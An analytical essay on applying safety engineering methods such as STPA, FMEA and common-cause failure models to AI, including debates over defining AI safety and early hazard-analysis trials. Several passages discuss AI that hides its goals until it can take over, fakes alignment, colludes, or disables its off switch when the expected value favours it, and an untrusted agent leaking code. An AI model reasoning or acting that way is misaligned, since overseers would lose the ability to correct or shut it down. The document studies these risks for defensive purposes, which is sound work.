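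These methods can go badly wrong. Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while some engineers thought one in 100 was more realistic. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. The tsunami that flooded the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 was more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for. Engineers design a system to survive a set of "design basis events", and Bloomfield and Rushby describe surviving anything worse as much more difficult. For AI, they doubt that anyone could easily list enough design basis events to begin with.

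Nuclear engineers also have a theory that AI researchers lack. They know that a chain reaction grows if each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other to split. As Adler notes, no one knows the corresponding threshold for AI. So the methods can be applied to AI, but without most of the knowledge that makes them work in a reactor.

How much this matters depends on whether smaller failures come first. In the discussion under *A non review*, a commenter who works on alignment argues that they will. Developers release gradually more capable models and give them longer and more responsible jobs, so the commenter expects a growing tendency to pursue hidden goals to cause visible trouble well before any model could kill everyone. It would be strange, on this view, if AI systems that still failed at other tasks always managed to hide their intentions. If disaster came anyway, it would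 be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

Others reply that fixing every visible failure does not test the last step, when a system could take over, because a system clever enough to succeed might also wait until then. Both sides can be right, since early failures would teach engineers a lot but couldn't show that the lessons hold for the final step. An engineer would treat that step as NASA treated the landing, and rehearse everything that comes before it.

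Early failures are also no use if people don't notice them. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth describes a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers soon stop their software from reporting errors, but customers have as many problems as before. Wentworth thinks that training an AI system on human ratings similarly removes the faults that raters notice and rewards the system for the ones they overlook.

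He also imagines someone who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage. It works perfectly, and the owner puts the plans online. The owner never thought to ask whether someone could turn the design into a bomb, and no amount of testing the generator would have prompted that question.

Both stories describe problems that safety engineers work on. Leveson warns about incentives like the executive's when she says that blame is the enemy of safety. Engineers doing a hazard analysis of a fusion generator would surely ask whether it could explode. They would have more trouble with leaded petrol, another of Wentworth's examples, because its harm to people took decades of large-scale use to show up. Wentworth's best point may be that non-experts can't easily tell which experts to trust. Hazard analysis doesn't solve that problem, because it depends on experts.

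### Safeguards that fail together

Three of Hendrycks's layers of defence, each of which misses 10% of dangerous events, would together miss only 0.1% if their misses were independent.

Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's misses share a cause that defeats all three safeguards at once, such as a way of wording a request that none of their designers thought of. This cause lets through 2% of dangerous events. Each safeguard independently misses another 8%, and all three miss the same event this way about 0.05% of the time. In total, about 2% of dangerous events get through, roughly 20 times as many as before.

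Reliability engineers have used this calculation since the 1970s. They call it the beta-factor model, after the letter β for the share of failures with a common cause. If each of *n* safeguards misses a proportion *p* of events, the proportion that gets past all of them is roughly

P = βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

| Safeguards | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if a fifth of misses share a cause |
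|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

In the last column, the fourth safeguard adds almost nothing. Making the first three less alike would help much more. If only 2% of their misses shared a cause instead of 20%, the three together would miss about 0.3% of events.

Fukushima is the standard example of a common-cause failure. The plant had several backup generators in case one broke down, but most were where the same flood could reach them.

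Software engineers learned a similar lesson from an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. They had 27 programmers or teams write the same program separately, then ran all the versions on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that using different designs probably makes a system safer, but that engineers can rarely say by how much.

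This objection comes from safety engineering as much as from its critics. Engineers lack a value for β for AI safeguards. They can estimate it for pumps from years of breakdown records, but the records for AI safeguards are short and the models keep changing.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for common causes of failure among seven proposed AI alignment techniques. They considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail and judged whether each technique was vulnerable to each condition. They judged the technique vulnerable in 27 of the 49 combinations and not vulnerable in 19, with 3 unclear.

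| Condition | Techniques vulnerable, out of 7 | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A system applies its alignment training in dangerous ways in new situations | 6 | 0 |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| A system starts pretending to be aligned early in its development | 4 | 0 |
| Training on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a system misbehave widely | 4 | 0 |
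| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with one another | 3 | 1 |
| Developers can't or won't accept the extra cost of safety | 2 | 1 |

The techniques that are cheapest to use share the most weaknesses. In the first, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model on the ratings. In the second, another AI system does the rating. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge the second and third vulnerable to the same six conditions, and the first to five of those six. A company that used all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent techniques would provide.

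Other pairs of techniques look more promising, such as debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns inside a network that are associated with ideas such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. According to the table, the only condition that could make both fail is dangerous behaviour in new situations. But Dung and Mai knew of no one who had built debate into a highly capable general system, so it is uncertain whether the two techniques would work together.

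The counts are only a rough guide. Dung and Mai relied on theoretical judgement, not experiments, and they describe their analysis as highly exploratory. In their text, they also treat three more combinations as vulnerable, though their table marks two of these as safe and one as unclear. Including them would make the total 30. The figure of 27 out of 49 also doesn't give a value for β, because they count a condition if it creates any serious chance of failure, and some of these conditions may never arise.

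Dung and Mai also deliberately left out safety tests, monitoring and controls on what a system can do, which may fail for different reasons. Learning to deceive its human raters doesn't give a model a way around a missing network cable. Engineers would want at least one such safeguard among the layers, and they would check that the layers don't all depend on the same people, software or power supply.

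## Whether AI safety should be defined as engineering

An AI company can use safety engineering methods, such as fault trees, without calling its researchers engineers. Some people seem to want to go further and define AI safety by its use of engineering methods, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue would be a mistake. Their argument works well for theories about how AI agents would behave, but badly for the design of rules and institutions.

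### Three definitions and a dilemma

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions of AI safety. On the *Safety Conception*, a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The *Catastrophic Conception* limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophes from future systems. The *Engineering Conception* is the strong claim that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, so whether research belongs to the field depends on whether it uses safety engineering's methods.

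The Safety Conception is broad, but it excludes some research, such as work that mainly seeks justice for people whom AI has already harmed and work on using AI to improve political representation. Its defenders think many researchers would accept this definition if asked but don't follow it in practice.

Their case against the Engineering Conception runs roughly as follows:

1. A good definition of AI safety should explain why its central projects belong together, and it should help people reduce harm from AI.
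2. If "AI safety is continuous with safety engineering" means only that both fields try to prevent harm, the word "engineering" adds nothing to the Safety Conception.
3. If it means that AI safety researchers must use engineering's methods, it excludes research that is already central to the field.
4. Excluding that research would leave the definition worse at explaining the field and worse at reducing harm.
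5. The Safety Conception is therefore the better definition.

Defining AI safety as engineering would exclude research such as Bostrom's argument about why machines would gather resources, Joseph Carlsmith's attempt to estimate the risk from power-seeking AI, and Yonadav Shavit's work on rules for training very large models. Much technical work would still qualify. For example, Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that a study of agents that game their rewards can count as hazard identification.

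### Two tests and three imagined communities

The two requirements in the first step come from "conceptual engineering", in which philosophers ask what a concept is for and which version of it would best serve that purpose.

To test how well each definition explains the field, Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what a philosophical paper on power-seeking has in common with a program that spots unusual inputs. Under the Safety Conception, the answer is simply that both aim to prevent harm from AI. This definition also connects problems that researchers often study separately. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data.

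Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities to test which definition of AI safety would reduce harm. In the Safe Scenario, people rank projects only by how much harm they expect them to prevent, and governments consult anyone who knows how to prevent it. In the Catastrophic Scenario, people consider only catastrophes from future systems. In the Engineering Scenario, projects must use recognisable engineering methods, and governments consult engineers. They expect the Safe Scenario to do best, because the other two communities discard useful projects before comparing them.

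This result is almost built into the descriptions. If *A* is the set of all projects, *E* the set that use engineering methods, and h(x) the harm that project *x* would prevent, then

max h(x) over A ≥ max h(x) over E

simply because A contains everything in E. But real funders don't know h(x) and have to estimate it. Suppose a funder can choose one engineering project that will certainly prevent 10 units of harm, or one of 20 theoretical projects that would each prevent 5. If the funder's estimates for the theoretical projects can be wrong by up to 10 units either way, the most promising of the 20 will look as if it prevents about 14. The funder will probably choose it and prevent half as much harm as someone who had considered only engineering.

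A careful funder could avoid this by trusting uncertain estimates less, without banning theory. So the example shows only that the comparison depends on how well people can judge research, not that the Engineering Scenario is better. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves make a related point when they say that technical work is much easier to assess on systems that already exist.

Defining AI safety as engineering also wouldn't determine what gets funded, because a government could pay for philosophy under another heading. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the definition would still affect funding and political influence, which seems likely, but they don't show by how much.

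### What Weidinger and colleagues actually proposed

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's main example of the Engineering Conception is a Google DeepMind paper, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). In it, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues argue that testing the technology alone cannot establish whether an AI system is safe. They propose three layers of evaluation. For misinformation, evaluators would measure how often a system gets facts wrong, then whether its users believe the errors, and finally whether the spread of misinformation damages public trust in the media. Their survey of existing tests, which ran to October 2023, found that most covered only what the system could do.

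According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, Weidinger and colleagues unite AI ethics and AI safety through "their subsumption within the larger discipline of (sociotechnical) safety engineering". Weidinger and colleagues describe their approach more modestly, as "inspired by" system safety. Twenty pages later, they suggest that it could help to "coordinate work between these communities", but they credit advances in generative AI, not safety engineering, with bringing the communities together. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the two passages one after the other, which makes them look like a single argument.

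Weidinger and colleagues write that, "as in other fields of safety engineering", more standardised and independent evaluation would probably make AI safer. The word "other" implies that they already see the evaluation of AI as one of those fields. But a passing remark is weak evidence of how they would define AI safety, and it doesn't exclude research that uses different methods.

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) also overstate the paper's position, saying that it calls for AI safety research to be "fully subsumed" within safety science.

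Hendrycks would have been a better example of the Engineering Conception, since he calls AI safety a special case of safety engineering. So would Khlaaf, although she objects to counting alignment as safety because of its subject rather than its methods. Perhaps few people defend the Engineering Conception in exactly the form that Harding and Kirk-Giannini attack.

People also disagree about what engineering's methods are. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) organises research on building trustworthy AI by what it calls the "classic safety engineering framework", in which developers specify the behaviour they want, design a system to match and verify that it does. Khlaaf would call much of this requirements engineering. (The document covers risk assessment under a separate heading.)

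### Governance as part of engineering

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say the Engineering Conception makes AI safety a "largely technical" field. But they also describe safety engineers as studying sociotechnical systems, which combine technology with the people and institutions around it. Whether rules for AI companies count as engineering depends on which description is right.

Leveson's system safety is not largely technical. *Engineering a Safer World*, her 2012 book, describes a "hierarchical safety control structure" in which regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operators and operators control machines, while information about problems travels back up. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of slides on her approach, calls for safety requirements at every level, "not just technical level". She has also taken this approach to politicians, advising a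 US Senate committee on offshore drilling in *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* (2011), about a year after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

A licence to train large AI models fits easily into this structure. Suppose a law requires one for any training run above a certain amount of computing power. The regulator controls the developer by granting or refusing licences, and learns what the developer is doing from reports of its computing use. An engineer using STPA would ask when each decision could be dangerous, then use the problems found to suggest changes to the law. For example, the regulator might license a developer whose safeguards don't work, or withdraw a licence only after someone has stolen the model. A developer might also split one large training run into several small ones so the regulator never hears about it.

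Engineers can't determine whether a government has the right to forbid the training of an AI model. They can't determine whether it has the right to forbid a nuclear reactor either, but people still regard reactor licensing as part of nuclear safety.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that if engineering covers every attempt to control harm, it is just the Safety Conception under another name. But Leveson's methods are more specific, because they require an analyst to identify which losses matter, which conditions could lead to them, who can prevent those conditions and what information that person needs. Working out how an AI licence could fail involves most of this analysis, which is missing from a bare argument that governments should license AI. The broad reading of engineering can therefore include governance without including every attempt to control harm.

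### Theories about what agents would do

Theoretical work on whether AI agents would seek power fits less easily. A simple version of the argument concerns an agent with an off switch. Suppose the agent will achieve something it values at *V* if it keeps running and nothing if someone switches it off, which will happen with probability *p*. Disabling the switch costs it *c*. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it can expect (1 − p)V. If it disables the switch, it gets V − c. It therefore does better by disabling the switch whenever

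pV > c

If V is 100 and there is a 10% chance of shutdown, disabling the switch is worthwhile if doing so sacrifices less than 10 in value. The calculation is the same whether the agent's goal is to cure cancer or make paperclips.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini list the philosopher Elliott Thornley among the authors that the Engineering Conception would exclude. In 2024 he published more careful results, proving that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. In his title, he calls this "an AI engineering puzzle for decision theorists".

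Safety engineers could use such a theorem. Factory workers sometimes tape down a safety switch because it slows them down, so engineers already ask why someone might defeat a safeguard. The inequality gives a reason an AI agent might do so. But a hazard analysis probably wouldn't produce the theorem, because it starts from a particular system, while Thornley starts from general assumptions about rational choice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right that a definition based on engineering methods would exclude his kind of work, or admit it only as a source of ideas for engineers.

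This kind of work is a much smaller part of the field now than it was at the start, but it can still matter a great deal, as celestial mechanics does in Soares's rocket analogy.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini go too far when they say that "no analogue exists in traditional safety engineering" for harms from autonomous AI. Human operators also have goals of their own, and some hide their mistakes. The armed forces require two people to launch a nuclear missile partly because one of them might want to start a war. *Engineering a Safer World*, a forum essay that shares its title with Leveson's book, applies systems thinking to loss of control over AI. Its author, who modelled this risk for the UK government, finds that the approach helps define a "slippery" idea.

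The comparison with human operators has limits. Unlike a missile officer, an AI system might be able to copy itself to another site, and it may be more likely to outwit everyone who designed its safeguards. But engineers can start work without a close analogue, as they did when system safety began and nobody had long experience of keeping fuelled missiles in silos.

### Which harms count

The Engineering Conception restricts the methods AI safety can use but not the harms it can address. A researcher could use STPA to study unfair hiring, and Leveson and Thomas teach its use for system properties other than safety. But if AI safety became part of the safety profession, it might also adopt the profession's priorities, which have traditionally been to prevent death, injury and property damage, and more recently environmental damage.

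Habli and McDermid (2024), safety engineers at the University of York, ask in *AI Safety* whether their profession can widen its scope. Of the six cases they compare, only one, a self-driving car that misreads stop signs, is about safety on the traditional view.

Habli and McDermid prefer a wider scope. They would still focus on physical, psychological and environmental harm, but would also count moral and social problems that contribute to it. This scope would include a health screening system that works less well for patients with dark skin, a medical tool that weakens trust in doctors' judgement, and fake news that weakens confidence in regulators. They are less sure about AI that gives racially biased sentencing advice, because its direct impact is harder to establish. This is odd, since extra years in prison directly harm the prisoner. The difficulty seems to come from the profession's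 list of harms.

Habli and McDermid also co-wrote *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a draft paper that sets a firmer limit on what counts as AI safety. It would include psychological harm but leave "systemic" harms, such as discrimination and damage to democracy, to the wider field of ethical AI. Fearnley and colleagues argue that existing methods can't assess risks that take many years to develop and depend on politics and culture.

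They show how engineers could handle psychological harm with a bow-tie diagram. In their example, a chatbot's abusive message goes in the middle. The left side lists its causes, such as poor monitoring, and measures to prevent it, such as more testing. The right side lists the harm to the user and measures to limit it, such as a cap on chatbot use. No comparable diagram would capture the decline of a democracy, but that is an argument about today's methods, and better ones could change the answer.

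In their paper on concept creep, Fearnley and Habli describe both social injustice and existential risk as additions to safety's older meaning. But human extinction would consist largely of deaths, which engineers have always tried to prevent, so it is odd to call existential risk new. Their case is stronger when they point to the fear that people might survive but lose control of their future.

Other critics reject the idea that social harms are less serious. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that anti-Black racism is catastrophic and that AI safety researchers overlook this because of who decides what "catastrophic" means. It adds that these researchers' view has shaped the safety frameworks of leading AI companies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would stop using catastrophe to decide what counts as AI safety, whereas *Whose Safety?* keeps the concept but disputes how people apply it.

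*Contesting AI Safety*, published in Tech Policy Press, objects that automated systems harm marginalised groups in their normal operation. Safety engineers know that a system, like the English reactor, can do harm without breaking down. But the reactor's owners didn't want a leak, while an agency may be content with a system that treats some people unfairly. Someone has to decide whose losses count before a hazard analysis can begin.

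*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Because this definition depends on which risks count as acceptable, Habli asks to whom they are acceptable, and wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision.

### Five projects under three definitions

The table compares the Safety Conception with two readings of engineering. On the narrow reading, researchers apply technical methods to an AI system to prevent the kinds of harm safety engineers have traditionally dealt with. On the broad reading, they apply Leveson's approach to the whole system, including its institutions, and may consider any harm.

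| Project | Safety Conception | Narrow engineering | Broad engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection: a program flags scans unlike those a medical AI learned from | Yes, if the aim is to prevent harm | Yes | Yes |
| Bias measurement: researchers test whether a hiring model favours men | Yes, if the aim is to prevent harm | Mostly no, because the harm isn't a traditional one | Yes, if they trace how the bias harms people and who could prevent it |
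| A theorem about shutdown | Yes, if the aim is to prevent harm | No | Not by itself, though engineers can use the result |
| Licensing rules for large models | Yes, if the aim is to prevent harm | No | Yes, if the authors analyse how the rules control a hazard |
| Accident investigation | Yes, if the aim is to prevent another accident; no, if it is only to compensate victims | Only the technical part | Yes |

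Every entry in the Safety Conception column depends on the researchers' aims. Two teams could write the same anomaly detector, one to protect patients and the other to tidy a database, and only the first would be doing AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a similar objection to the Catastrophic Conception, that two papers could report similar experiments and only one would count because only that one mentioned future systems. Their own definition is partly open to the same objection.

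Bias measurement shows that engineers can demand more than the Safety Conception requires. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes how engineers measure risk in two steps, first connecting what people value to something observable and then using probability to deal with uncertainty. Many AI tests produce only a score. Weidinger and colleagues found 83 tests of how AI systems represent different groups, and about one in six covered bias linking gender with occupation. Such a test may show that a model associates nurses with women, but not how likely a male nurse is to lose a job because of that association.

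Companies could abuse either a narrow or a vague definition of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that a narrow one would let AI developers boast about safety while ignoring important research. Fearnley and Habli cite the danger that a vague one lets developers pass off general improvements in their models as progress on safety.

The theorem is the only project in the table that the Safety Conception can include and broad engineering excludes entirely. For the other four, the two definitions differ mainly in how much analysis they require. Both are compatible with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical advice that researchers on social and catastrophic harms should publish in the same places and that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

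Habli and McDermid leave open whether safety engineering should expand or a new AI safety profession should form. In the meantime, their doctoral centre at York aims to train 60 students, drawing on AI, safety science, philosophy, law and the social sciences.

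## Trials of hazard analysis on AI systems

If safety engineering is useful for AI, applying its methods to an AI system should reveal hazards that the developers overlooked and can do something about. Since 2022, several groups have tried hazard analysis on AI systems or asked people in the industry whether they would use it. Most of these groups were interested in STPA, which is easier to judge after seeing one complete analysis.

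### STPA on an agent that pays bills

Suppose a small company connects an AI agent to its email and bank account. The agent reads invoices, writes to suppliers and pays them. A finance manager gives it instructions, keeps a list of approved accounts and can suspend the agent at any time.

The analyst begins with the losses, meaning outcomes that the people involved can't accept. For this company, they might be:

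- L1: the company loses money.
- L2: confidential information gets out.
- L3: a supplier gets into difficulty because the company hasn't paid.

The analyst then works back from the losses to the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough.

- H1: the system pays money that the company doesn't owe (L1).
- H2: the system leaves a genuine bill unpaid after its due date (L1, L3).
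- H3: the system sends confidential information to someone who shouldn't have it (L2).

Reversing a hazard gives a rule, such as "The system must not pay money that the company doesn't owe."

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The manager is at the top and controls the agent through her instructions, the approved list and her power to suspend it. The agent controls the payments by sending orders to the bank, and it also emails suppliers. Feedback goes back up the diagram. The bank and the suppliers reply to the agent, and the agent sends the manager a summary every evening.

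Each controller also has a *process model*, its picture of what is going on. The diagram already shows a weakness, because the manager's picture of the agent's work comes entirely from the agent.

In the third step, the analyst checks each control action for four ways it could be unsafe. The table shows this for three actions.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Given at the wrong time | Lasts too long or stops too soon |
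|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent orders a payment | It doesn't pay a genuine bill by the due date (H2) | It pays a forged invoice (H1) | It pays for goods before the manager has agreed to buy them (H1) | It keeps up a monthly payment after the contract ends (H1) |
| Agent sends an email | It doesn't ask a supplier to confirm new bank details (H1) | It sends one supplier's prices to another (H3) | It asks for confirmation after it has paid (H1) | Doesn't apply |
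| Manager suspends the agent | She leaves it running after it has paid a forged invoice (H1) | She suspends it needlessly when bills are due (H2) | She suspends it after the money has gone (H1) | She restarts it before anyone has found the fault (H1) |

The analyst doesn't yet consider how likely these events are, or whether the company already has a safeguard against them.

The last step is to find causes. The agent might pay a forged invoice because a fraudster had emailed to say that a supplier had changed banks, which would make its process model wrong. Perhaps nobody phoned the supplier to check. Or the manager might have told the agent to put avoiding late fees above everything else, so it paid before checking the invoice. The manager might then suspend the agent too late because it had treated the invoice as genuine and reported nothing unusual in its evening summary.

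A control action can also fail to have its intended effect. Suppose the manager suspends the agent on Thursday, but twelve of its payments are already in the bank's queue and go out on Friday. The manager acted in time, the agent stopped, and the bank carried out valid orders.

The analyst turns these causes into requirements. The bank should report payments directly to the manager, and suspending the agent should also cancel its queued payments. If the company adds a guard like Bloomfield and Rushby's, the analyst would also ask who can change the approved list and what proof they need.

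### FMEA on the same agent

An engineer using FMEA would go through the agent's parts instead. The engineer scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), for how often it is likely to occur (O) and for how hard it is to detect (D), then multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

With invented scores, part of the list might look like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
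|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader | Reads £1,250 as £12,500 | Company overpays | 7 | 3 | 4 | 84 |
| Payment software | Sends an order twice | Company pays twice | 6 | 2 | 3 | 36 |
| Email connection | Stops working overnight | Replies go out late | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |

These are real problems, and the scores rank them by which to fix first, which STPA doesn't do. But the ranking can be misleading. A failure that would bankrupt the company might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, the same as a minor nuisance that scores 2 × 5 × 4. The occurrence scores may also be little more than guesses, given Khlaaf's objection that software has no rate of random breakdown to measure.

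FMEA would probably miss the twelve queued payments, because no part failed. It would probably also miss the manager's reliance on the agent's own summaries. A thoughtful engineer might notice both, but nothing in the procedure leads to them.

### What practitioners thought of the methods

In the summer of 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). The interviewer explained FMEA using the example of a car tyre, and STPA using a new surgical technique, spending about five minutes on each. Participants then discussed how they might apply each method to a system they had assessed before.

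Most of the practitioners liked the structure of FMEA and STPA. Their existing methods varied from project to project, and they had no agreed definition of the risks they were supposed to manage. They thought FMEA took too little account of the people who use a system. They preferred STPA's starting point, which is what those people could lose, but found the rest of it less familiar. One product manager said that such methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person.

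They also wondered how either method would work for a model with no defined use. The bill-paying agent has a short list of actions, but the language model inside it could do almost anything. One researcher doubted that anyone could list a large model's functions, because those functions have no clear boundaries inside the network.

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that these were first impressions from people with no expertise in safety engineering. The interviews show that practitioners were interested in the methods, but not that the methods find hazards. Some participants wanted concrete evidence of what STPA could deliver before exploring it further. In an earlier study with eight participants, Martelaro and colleagues concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

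Rismani and colleagues also point out that neither method can determine whether a technology is good for society. An engineer could use FMEA to make gender-guessing software slightly safer, but that wouldn't address the objection that such guesses shouldn't be automated at all.

For *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (2024), Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues interviewed twelve Dutch professionals who design, manage or supervise machine learning for public decisions. They compared the interviews with Leveson's ideas about system safety and concluded that the interviewees paid too little attention to stating safety goals and limits, to building structures that enforce them, and to the way systems drift towards higher risk. TU Delft's *How system safety can make Machine Learning systems safer* gives the resulting practical advice, such as deciding in advance which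 accidents a system must not cause.

The advice is sensible, but the study is weak evidence for it. Delfos and colleagues started from the hypothesis that system safety was the right way to look at machine learning, so they counted any missing system-safety idea as a gap. The gaps show that Dutch officials don't think like Leveson, but the study included no trial of hazard analysis that could have tested whether their systems would be safer if they did.

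### Image generators, sepsis alarms and insulin pumps

In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues used FMEA and STPA on text-to-image software. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had developed, evaluated or managed the release of such software. The lead author then carried out both analyses on each of three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with other software, and using the finished product to make art. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours.

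Although the researchers had not adapted either method to look for social and ethical problems, they found these as well as ordinary faults. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) reports that the STPA of image generators yielded 22 unsafe control actions for preparing the data, 16 for combining the models and 9 for use.

Many of these concerned the relationship between the team that builds the product and the team that sets its ethical requirements. If the ethics team has too much work and delivers its requirements late, the product team may launch with filters designed for something else. Those filters might be too strict and block harmless requests from artists, or too loose and let through sexual images.

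One person applied both FMEA and STPA to the same material, but this wasn't a clean comparison, because anything the analyst noticed while using one method could carry over to the other. The study also had no separate team looking for problems in the usual way, so it can't show what either method added. The researchers call the analysis "solely illustrative". They later judged STPA more structured and better at finding hazards that arise from how a company works, and based a guideline for AI developers on it.

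*From Silos to Systems* presents that guideline and adds two medical systems. One is a Dutch hospital's model for predicting late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. The main source for this case was a published paper. The other is a Canadian project to build software that learns how much insulin to give a person with diabetes. For this case, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months.

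One hazard in the sepsis analysis was that the training data might contain signs of a doctor's suspicions. For example, if doctors order extra blood tests when they suspect sepsis, the model could learn to look for the tests. It would do well on old records but give no early warning. This is a serious problem, but machine-learning developers already know it as label leakage, so the hospital may not have needed STPA to find it. Rismani and colleagues also checked their hazards against published research and with experts, which makes the hazards more likely to be real but also more likely to have been known already.

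The control diagram was more revealing because it showed that the same software can create different hazards under different hospital rules. Doctors control how the model is used if they may ignore the sepsis alarm, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the model in effect controls them and belongs above them in the diagram.

Like Raji and Dobbe, Rismani and colleagues warn against testing the model alone, because that would miss harm caused by a doctor misreading the alarm. But STPA is only one way to study the whole system.

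They found that STPA's steps worked for AI with some changes. For example, they widened the list of losses to include privacy and creativity, and added causes that arise when developers retrain a model or people start using it for something new. They warn that the results depend on the analyst's values and assumptions, and recommend comparing the lists several analysts produce.

None of this shows that the analysis made a system safer. The sepsis model was running in the background when it was studied, and doctors were not using it. The guideline also stops before the analyst turns causes into safety requirements, which is when developers would start making changes.

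### Applying STPA to frontier AI

In 2025, researchers began using STPA on the more capable systems that worry alignment researchers. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a scenario in which an AI company does its own research with the help of an agent it doesn't fully trust, and the agent might send the company's secret code to outsiders. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this scenario.

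Mylius lists six losses and refers to 18 hazards, then follows one loss and one hazard through the analysis. One cause he finds is a software fault that lets the agent's memory keep information the company thinks it has erased. Another is commercial pressure. Staff notice an attempted leak but put off shutting the agent down because they have urgent research to finish, and the security team lacks the authority to insist.

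He concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. He could not show that they do miss them, because no second team analysed the same scenario without STPA. He also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The original safety case was intended only as a sketch, so the gaps he found in it are weak evidence about what a full one would miss. The scenario was hypothetical, so the analysis could not lead to changes in a real system.

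Still, Mylius's comparison of STPA with current practice is fair. According to him, the safety frameworks of leading AI companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of finding hazards, but no systematic method. STPA could improve on that without being the best method available.

The best evidence he cites of a practical benefit comes from Google. Two engineers there spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of one of the company's services. They estimated that doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The failures were real, but the pilot was not about AI safety. The estimate was also made in hindsight, when it is easier to see how an incident could have been prevented, and John Thomas, who co-wrote the published account, also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

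In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) produced a table of prompts for other analysts to use in the last step of STPA, rather than an analysis of one company. They took a simple control structure, in which people control a process that contains an AI system, and went through its parts to see how control could break down. One entry describes an AI that has goals its controllers don't know about and obeys the off switch only when doing so doesn't interfere with those goals.

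They expect wrong timing and wrong duration to be particularly difficult problems for AI, because an AI system can act much faster than the people in charge of it. For example, the bill-paying agent could send hundreds of payments while the manager was reading about the first.

An analyst who used this table would at least consider misaligned goals, which a list of broken parts would leave out. But knowing that an agent might have the wrong goals doesn't help anyone correct them, and Barrett and colleagues say their framework doesn't address alignment. They also leave out interacting AI agents, systems that improve themselves, and people who deliberately undermine the controls. They say it is an open question whether the framework would work for a superintelligent system. They suggest that if nobody could control such a system, trying to draw its control structure might at least make this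 clear before anyone built it.

They did not compare their framework with one based on another method, and they don't claim that it is the best. They cite Leveson's work on systems without AI as evidence that STPA finds hazards that other methods miss. For AI systems, they cite Mylius, whose study had no comparison group, so their paper adds little to the evidence from his.

### When AI does the analysis

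Mylius suggests that language models could do part of the work, since STPA divides it into small steps that people can check. This would make the method cheaper, but a tool that overlooks a hazard could contribute to an accident.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes applying STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis. The hazards it lists include a report that is emailed before anyone has resolved its errors, and a doctored system description that misdirects the analysis. The developers derived 29 principles from the analysis and linked each one to the point in the tool's code that enforces it.

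This is the clearest case here of an analysis that shaped a working system, although the people who did the analysis had also built the tool. They found new hazards by applying STPA to a new kind of system. Engineers normally apply it to an aircraft or an infusion pump and not to their own software, which is why the paper describes the hazards as ones that "classical STPA never raises". The result doesn't show that another method would have missed them.

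Some people who design agents like the one that pays bills also know about STPA. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) cites both the STPA handbook and Mylius.

### What a controlled comparison would need

Researchers could test STPA by giving several teams the same AI system and the same information about it, and randomly assigning each team to use STPA, FMEA or the developer's usual mixture of workshops and discussions. All the teams should have the same number of hours and enough training. Mylius thinks the training would take a few weeks for someone who already works in system safety.

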